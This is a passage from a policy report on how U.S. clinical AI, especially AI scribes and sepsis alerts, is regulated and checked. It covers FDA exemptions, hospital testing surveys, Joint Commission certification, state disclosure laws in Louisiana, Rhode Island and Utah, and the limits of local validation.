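The FDA's rules also give scribe companies a reason to leave some problems unsolved. Paul Boyer complained that his scribe misses the rapid speech of manic patients. If Abridge built a scribe that analysed patients' voices for signs of mania, it would probably count as a medical device. The FDA already lists as a device software that diagnoses bronchitis from a recording of someone coughing or reading aloud. A scribe that doesn't analyse the patient's tone can be sold without review, even though its notes may leave out something the therapist needs.

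An AI scribe that suggests diagnoses might remain exempt. The FDA will not regulate software that gives a doctor several possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, or just one if the others are very unlikely. A scribe that warned that a patient was having a heart attack would not be exempt, because the doctor would have to act at once.

Even for routine cases, the scribe's maker would have to let the doctor review the basis for each suggestion. This may be hard with a large language model, which can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA also expects the inputs to include all important information. Anderson's bench test found that scribes often miss key facts, so a diagnosis based on their notes could easily fail to meet that expectation.

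A chatbot's regulatory status can change from one question to the next. A doctor who asks how a drug works is using the chatbot like a textbook. If the doctor then asked whether a particular patient with kidney disease and three other prescriptions should take the drug, the FDA would probably treat the answer as decision support, which could be exempt if the chatbot linked to the guidelines and studies behind it. If the doctor asked what to do about a patient who was collapsing, the urgency would count against an exemption. Developers can't control what doctors type, but a product's legal status depends on its intended use, so companies have an incentive to describe their chatbots as reference works however doctors use them.

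### The case for regulating lightly

Premarket review works best for products that stay the same, but generative AI keeps changing. Fox and colleagues could not find out which versions of the AI scribes they were testing. If the FDA took a year to review a scribe, doctors might get a model that its maker had already improved on several times. If the maker could update the scribe freely after approval, the review would soon be out of date.

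Delay would also hurt clinicians, since scribes seem to relieve exhaustion. Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so keeping an imperfect scribe off the market does not guarantee better records. The FDA has a limited number of reviewers, and it makes sense for them to focus on software that reads scans or raises emergency alarms rather than on drafts that a doctor has to sign. Harmed patients may still be able to sue.

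Most of this is a good argument against reviewing every AI scribe before sale. It is a weaker argument for having no federal check at all, because it relies on the doctor to catch the errors. In its guidance, the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The agency regulates urgent alarms partly because staff have no time to question them, and a doctor signing routine notes between appointments may not have time either.

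Not every hospital can make up for a lack of federal checks. The American Hospital Association has told the FDA that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lawsuits come only after someone has suffered harm and traced it to the software, and tracing it would be difficult if the AI scribe had deleted the recording.

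Requiring developers to publish test results would answer most of these objections without delaying sales. A developer could release an update as soon as it was ready if it also published how often the new version omitted or invented facts. The FDA can't impose that requirement on software that Congress has excluded from its authority. ONC could impose it on the AI that record vendors supply with certified software. The model card, with its fields for performance and outside tests, would have been an obvious place for the results.

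## How hospitals and states check AI tools themselves

From 28 December 2026, record vendors no longer have to explain their predictive tools, and the FDA reviews only some of them. Most of the remaining checks are left to the hospitals that buy AI and the states that license the clinicians who use it. A hospital can test a tool on its own patients, which neither ONC nor the FDA does, but many hospitals lack the staff to do so. States have focused on telling patients about AI, and the main laws on AI scribes don't require testing before use.

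### From purchase to withdrawal

A well-staffed hospital can take a new AI tool through six steps. It asks for documents, tests the tool on old records, runs it silently, launches it, monitors it and, if necessary, withdraws it. For a sepsis alert, the hospital's AI committee would first ask which patients the model learned from, who has tested it and how often it is wrong. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, also suggests asking how the vendor looked for bias and whether it will tune or validate the tool on patients like the hospital's own.

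Analysts then run the model on past records, where they already know which patients developed sepsis. They measure how many cases it would have caught, how early, and with how many false alarms. They can also compare the results for men and women or for different ethnic groups.

During a silent run, the model scores patients who are in the hospital now, but staff don't see the scores. This can expose faults that tests on old records miss. A laboratory result may be timed at 3 p.m. in the archive even though it reached the live system at 5 p.m., so a model tested on the archive would seem to give its warning two hours earlier than it could. The committee also learns how many alerts each ward would receive in a night.

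The hospital might decide who has to respond to the alert, then launch it on one or two wards first. It keeps monitoring the tool for as long as it runs, because patients change, laboratories replace equipment and vendors update their models. It also helps to decide in advance how bad the results must get before the hospital switches the tool off, since staff who rely on an alert may resist losing it.

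The federal model card helped with some of these steps more than others.

| Step | What the model card supplied | What a contract could demand instead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Up to 31 facts in a standard list | The same list, with a reason for every gap |
| Test on old records | The vendor's own results, for comparison | Those results, broken down by patient group |
| Silent run | Nothing directly | A trial period and access to the raw scores |
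| Launch | Intended uses, and uses the developer warned against | Written limits on use, and training for staff |
| Monitoring | The developer's schedule for checks and updates | Notice before each update, with a new set of facts |
| Withdrawal | Nothing directly | The right to switch the tool off without a penalty |

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require the 31 facts again with every model update and record which alerts staff override and how long each review takes. A contract that requires these facts could protect a hospital better than HTI-1 did, because it could cover tools from separate companies, which never needed a card, and stop a vendor from marking the important items as unavailable. But the hospital has to get the vendor to agree to the contract and then enforce it alone. Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend a contractual right to audit vendors, but that right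 concerns how vendors handle patients' data and would not by itself let a hospital inspect a model's accuracy.

A scribe is harder to test than a sepsis alert. Patients' records eventually show who had sepsis, so analysts can score the alert's predictions automatically. To score a scribe's note, someone has to compare it with the recording and decide which facts mattered.

Some hospitals save effort by reserving full reviews for riskier purchases. *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a health system that gives applications from known and trusted vendors "a timely and efficient review" and higher-risk tools a fuller evaluation. This makes sense when staff are scarce, but a vendor's reputation is a poor guide to how well any one model works. Epic was one of the best-known vendors when its sepsis model missed two thirds of the cases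 in Michigan.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The first national figures come from a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. It used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey with responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own or their health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias.

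According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own models reported local tests more often than those that used a model from their health record vendor. Hospitals were therefore less likely to test the kind of tool the federal model card later covered. They may have assumed that the vendor had already tested it, as many hospitals told California's attorney general.

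ONC published newer figures in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which also covers the next year's survey. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their record systems. Among those hospitals, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested some for bias, and 79% had monitored some after launch.

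Those percentages are much higher than Nong's, but they count even a hospital that tested only one of its 20 models. The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models is closer to what Nong measured. In one year, it rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. For monitoring, which the survey first asked about in 2024, the share was 58%. Fifteen percent of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias.

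Hospitals vary widely around these averages. The figures below average out to the national rates for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, so they seem to count that group.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
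| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

A hospital's independence seems to matter much more than its size. A small hospital in a large system can rely on the system's analysts, lawyers and AI committee, whereas an independent hospital has to hire its own or go without. The survey may also overstate how much small hospitals in systems test AI tools on their own patients, because it asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A rural hospital could therefore count a test that used only patients from the system's main city hospital.

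Independent hospitals are falling further behind those in health systems in testing their AI models for accuracy. From 2023 to 2024, the share that had done so rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. Healthcare Dive reported that Nong had already warned of a "growing digital divide" that could threaten patients' safety.

However, independent hospitals also use less predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of them had any, against 86% of hospitals in systems. The share of all hospitals in each group that used predictive AI without reporting an accuracy test of most of it was therefore nearly the same:

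- independent: 0.37 × 0.59 = 22%
- in a system: 0.86 × 0.24 = 21%

Patients at independent hospitals were not clearly more likely than other patients to encounter an untested model. That could change quickly, because the share of independent hospitals with predictive AI rose six percentage points in a year while their testing did not improve.

These surveys have some weaknesses. Only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to adjust for nonresponse. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may have judged the hospital's work generously. The survey asked whether hospitals had tested their models, but not what they found or whether they switched any off. It also ended in September 2024, before the model cards became compulsory, so it can't show whether the cards led to more testing.

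In 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI, a specific committee or task force was responsible for evaluating it and might have read the model cards. ONC published that figure in September 2025, three months before it proposed to end these disclosures on the grounds that busy clinicians did not use them.

Much less is known about how hospitals test generative AI. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a national analysis in which nearly a third of hospitals had built generative AI into their record systems by 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The hospitals with the most robust evaluation practices tended to move more cautiously. Testing may have turned up problems that slowed them down, or cautious managers may test more.

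Nearly half of 3,151 physicians surveyed by Doximity, a network for doctors, said their institution's AI policies were "still evolving", according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026). Meanwhile, Abridge supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year.

### Voluntary guidance and certification

The Joint Commission and CHAI released their guidance on 17 September 2025. It covers seven subjects, including privacy, staff training and bias, and applies to administrative software and AI scribes as well as tools that make clinical predictions. It does not cover how companies should build AI, and it does not certify that any product works.

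The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to base their monitoring of a tool on how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. They say hospitals should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often, and can check documentation tools "periodically". Periodic checks are reasonable for software that formats letters but may be too lenient for AI scribes. A scribe that halves the dose of a painkiller or invents an aspirin allergy can affect the next doctor's decision as directly as many alerts do. A hospital that carefully considered what could go wrong, as the guidance advises, would probably decide to check scribes more often.

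Perhaps the most useful recommendation is that hospitals anonymously report AI-related harm and near misses to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns. One hospital may see an AI scribe confuse two drug names once and treat it as bad luck. An organisation that receives the same report from 30 hospitals would recognise a fault in the product. But reporting is voluntary, and it misses the same problems as clinicians' edits and star ratings.

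On 1 June 2026, the Joint Commission announced a certification programme based on this work (Shroff, 2026, *Hospitals face a new test of artificial intelligence governance*). The standards cover governance, data management, bias, monitoring and transparency. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the programme does not evaluate individual AI products or judge which uses are appropriate.

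A certificate therefore shows patients that a hospital has a committee and a monitoring process, but not that its sepsis alert works. Certification could still lead to better tools if the committee rejects bad ones. Hospitals that already have such committees are probably the most likely to apply, so the programme may do least for the independent hospitals with the biggest gaps.

### What hospitals asked HHS for

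On 23 December 2025, the day after it announced the HTI-5 proposal, HHS published a request for information in the Federal Register asking the healthcare sector how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents more than 1,000 tax-paying hospitals and health systems, was among those that replied.

Officials summarised the replies at a public event on 25 June 2026, transcribed in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). They had heard three main requests: coordinated policies across HHS's agencies, help with implementing and governing AI, and help with evaluation. Arman Sharma, an HHS official, said that people look to the government for "a signal of what is good and what is bad", and described a demand for benchmarks that would start to measure what makes an AI tool good clinically.

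ARPA-H, an HHS agency that funds ambitious medical research, made the most substantial offer at the event. Its ADVOCATE programme is paying teams to develop an AI agent that could diagnose problems in patients with heart failure and change or prescribe their drugs. Other teams will build a system to supervise such agents after launch, and health systems will test the agents in randomised trials. Another agency, the Administration for Community Living, is running prize competitions for AI that helps people who care for relatives or clients at home. The FDA promised to release some ideas for comment soon, and it published its paper on generative AI in August.

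On 22 July, HHS joined the Genesis Mission, a federal AI research programme, with challenges on chronic disease, childhood cancer and drug discovery, according to AONL. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of HHS, announced a two-part "Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative" on 7 October, according to a headline on ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* page.

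Most of this supports new AI rather than helping hospitals judge the AI they already use. The ADVOCATE trials may become a good model for testing clinical agents, and few private companies would pay for anything as thorough. But the trials won't show whether a rural hospital's AI scribe leaves out allergies. In June, officials said HHS would do more on governance and benchmarking "over the coming weeks and months". Four months later, ONC ended the only federal requirement that record vendors explain how they validated their predictive tools. If HHS produces a shared benchmark, it could be more useful to hospitals than the model cards were.

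### What states now require

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). By the end of July, 33 had become law across 22 states. Most of the relevant duties in these laws concern notice, consent, therapy or human review.

| State rule | Main duty | In force since | Does it reach scribes? |
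|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, Act 649 | Tell the patient aloud before recording a visit for AI to transcribe | August 2026 | Yes |
| Rhode Island, notification act | Tell patients that AI is documenting the visit, and review the note | June 2026 | Yes |
| Rhode Island, mental health act | Get written consent for AI support in recorded therapy, and leave treatment decisions to the therapist | June 2026 | Yes, in therapy |
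| California, patient messages | Add a disclaimer to AI-written messages that no clinician has read | January 2025 | No |
| California, insurance decisions | Have a clinician decide whether care is medically necessary | January 2025 | No |
| Utah, draft on clinical AI | Define a clinician's "meaningful review" | Not in force | It would |

**Telling patients.** HIPAA has no specific rule that clinicians must tell patients about an AI scribe, as PYMNTS notes, so states have begun to write their own. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) requires licensed health professionals to "verbally disclose the use of any recording device, software, or service" before they record any part of a visit that AI will transcribe. Under a literal reading, a doctor might comply by saying "I'm recording this" without mentioning AI. In *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording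 of Patient Encounters*, the law firm AGG reads the duty as covering the AI as well, which is the safer reading to follow. The licensing board can discipline professionals who break the rule.

Rhode Island's law goes further. It requires the clinician or facility to tell patients that AI is documenting the visit and to check the note for accuracy afterwards, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The Senate sponsor, Pamela Lauria, a nurse practitioner, said in the Rhode Island Legislature's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients will be able to opt out. JUCM, an urgent care journal, also describes an opt-out, but Nixon Peabody's summary lists only the notice and the review.

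The law is also narrow in the types of AI it covers. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) explains that the law covers AI that documents a visit but not AI that reads an X-ray, so patients must be told about the first but not the second.

Other states have less specific rules. According to JUCM, Texas and Utah have general laws on disclosing AI, and Maine and Arizona have laws for fields such as behavioural health. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients unless a clinician reads them first.

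Louisiana's bill originally required clinicians to get a patient's verbal consent to AI transcription and to work without it if the patient refused. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill, and the act requires only disclosure. The law firm Phelps Dunbar still heads its summary of the act "Consent Requirement". A patient who objects can ask the doctor to stop recording, but the act does not oblige the doctor to agree.

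In Rhode Island, a therapist who uses AI for supplementary support and records or transcribes the session must first explain the AI and its purpose in writing and get the patient's written consent. States also have older laws on recording private conversations, which apply whether or not AI is involved. Some states require only one participant's consent, while California generally requires everyone's consent when a conversation is confidential.

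**Limits on AI therapy.** Rhode Island's mental health act bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or determine a treatment plan. It also bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may still use AI for administrative support if they keep control of clinical judgment, so an ordinary AI scribe appears to be lawful. The act exempts FDA-cleared tools.

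The same act states that professionals are not responsible for designs, algorithms or outputs that a vendor controls. This is in tension with the notification act, which makes clinicians check their notes. If a scribe turned a manic patient's hurried speech into a calm paragraph and the therapist missed the problem, the patient could cite the notification act, while the therapist could cite the limit on responsibility. A court would probably ask whether the therapist had reviewed the note with reasonable care.

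**Human review.** California law bars insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) discusses the wider set of state and federal patient protections in this area. The closest equivalent for AI scribes is Rhode Island's requirement that clinicians check the notes. Data Protection Report gives the example of catching "penny selling" written in place of "penicillin". A missing allergy is harder to spot than that kind of error, and the law gives clinicians no extra time to look for one.

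Utah is trying to define what counts as a proper review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state's AI office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft sorts clinical AI into three kinds:

- assistive systems, which draft notes or suggest diagnoses but take no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision
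- directive systems, which act before a provider has reviewed the action, under an approved written protocol
- integrated autonomous systems, which diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review

Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the specific patient before it reaches them. A doctor who approved 50 notes at once would presumably fail that test. The language has no legal force yet, and the state's office has called it "not set in stone". But it addresses a weakness in many rules on human review, which treat a signature as proof that somebody read the document.

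### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Patients have also sued. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action under California's privacy laws against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego. He alleged that his doctor's office had used Abridge's software to record a visit without his permission, and that his medical record nevertheless said he had consented. The allegations are unproven, and the complaint doesn't establish how the statement about consent got into the record. If the statement was false, the software may have invented it, since researchers have found invented facts in AI scribes' notes, or it may have come from a standard template.

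Such suits give hospitals a strong reason to ask permission to record, but they will probably do less to make notes accurate. California's recording law allows $5,000 for each violation, so a hospital that records thousands of patients without consent risks a very large bill. No similar penalty applies to a hospital whose AI scribe omits facts from thousands of notes, and each patient would have to show that an omission caused harm.

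Louisiana's Act 649 limits this risk by making professionals who fail to make the disclosure immune from civil liability, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AGG warns that clinicians are not fully protected, since other privacy and recording laws still apply.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. At the June event, Sharma presented this as a push against a "patchwork of conflicting state laws and regulations" that could slow innovation.

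An executive order can't override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. KFF reported that Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, and Tanner reported in November that medical AI still had no comprehensive federal framework. In December, *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) described states as moving ahead of the federal government. Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, told a *Newsweek* conference that hospitals should expect a patchwork for the next one to two years.

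The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit, because a company that sells one product in 50 states may need different disclosures, contracts and software settings for each. For scribes, however, the burden looks small so far. A hospital system with clinics in both Louisiana and Rhode Island could probably satisfy both states' scribe laws by telling every patient aloud, switching off the scribe for anyone who refuses, and checking every note. Therapy sessions would also need a written form.

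Scribe laws may also be harder to override than laws aimed at AI developers. Louisiana put its duty in the part of its code on licensing doctors, nurses and therapists, which states have traditionally controlled. A federal law protecting developers might not override it, depending on the wording. State rules requiring vendors to publish accuracy results would be easier to override, but they would do more to replace what HTI-5 removed.

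### What a hospital can't find out alone

For some purposes, a local test is better than any federal disclosure. Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model found weaknesses that did not appear in the company's own figures. Hospitals can also test tools that the cards never covered. In 2024, 52% of hospitals that used predictive AI had models from outside companies, and 50% had built some of their own. A hospital can repeat its test after an update, whereas a card would have shown only what the developer chose to measure.

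But a small hospital may have too few patients to learn much. Suppose that it treats 50 cases of sepsis in a year and a model catches 33 of them, or 66%. The usual margin of error for a share *p* measured on *n* cases is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 50) = 13 percentage points

The model's true catch rate could plausibly be from 53% to 79%. To narrow the margin of error to five points, the hospital would need about 345 cases, or nearly seven years of patients, and the vendor would have replaced the model by then. Seven similar hospitals that pooled their results could reach that margin in one year. Testing for bias would require even more cases, because the hospital would have to divide its 50 cases by race or sex.

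Brian Anderson has said that nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm. Even if a regulator set a minimum, this small hospital could not tell from a year's data whether its model met it.

Local tests also can't reveal some facts about a model. A hospital's analysts can measure how often it fails on their own patients, but only the developer knows whose records it was trained on. A large hospital system can refuse to buy the tool without that information. An independent hospital with 60 beds has little leverage, particularly if the tool comes with a record system that would be very expensive to replace. Hospitals could bargain together, or adopt CHAI's model card as a standard attachment to contracts, which would also spare vendors from answering the same questions in hundreds of different formats.

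A buyer as powerful as Medicare can press AI vendors to fix problems. In the first three months of WISeR, its AI pilot for approving treatments in advance, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to Nonalgorithmic. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Private hospitals are generally not subject to public records requests, so if one discovers that its AI scribe leaves out allergies, another may buy the same product without knowing. Contracts can also block disclosure, and they kept Veterans Health Administration researchers from reporting which of 11 scribes did best.

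States could help by collecting and publishing results. Several are setting up "sandboxes", where companies try out products under state supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports Brian Anderson's argument that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy. Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI helps patients renew existing prescriptions, is an early test of the idea. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot over patient safety concerns. In November the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every renewal.
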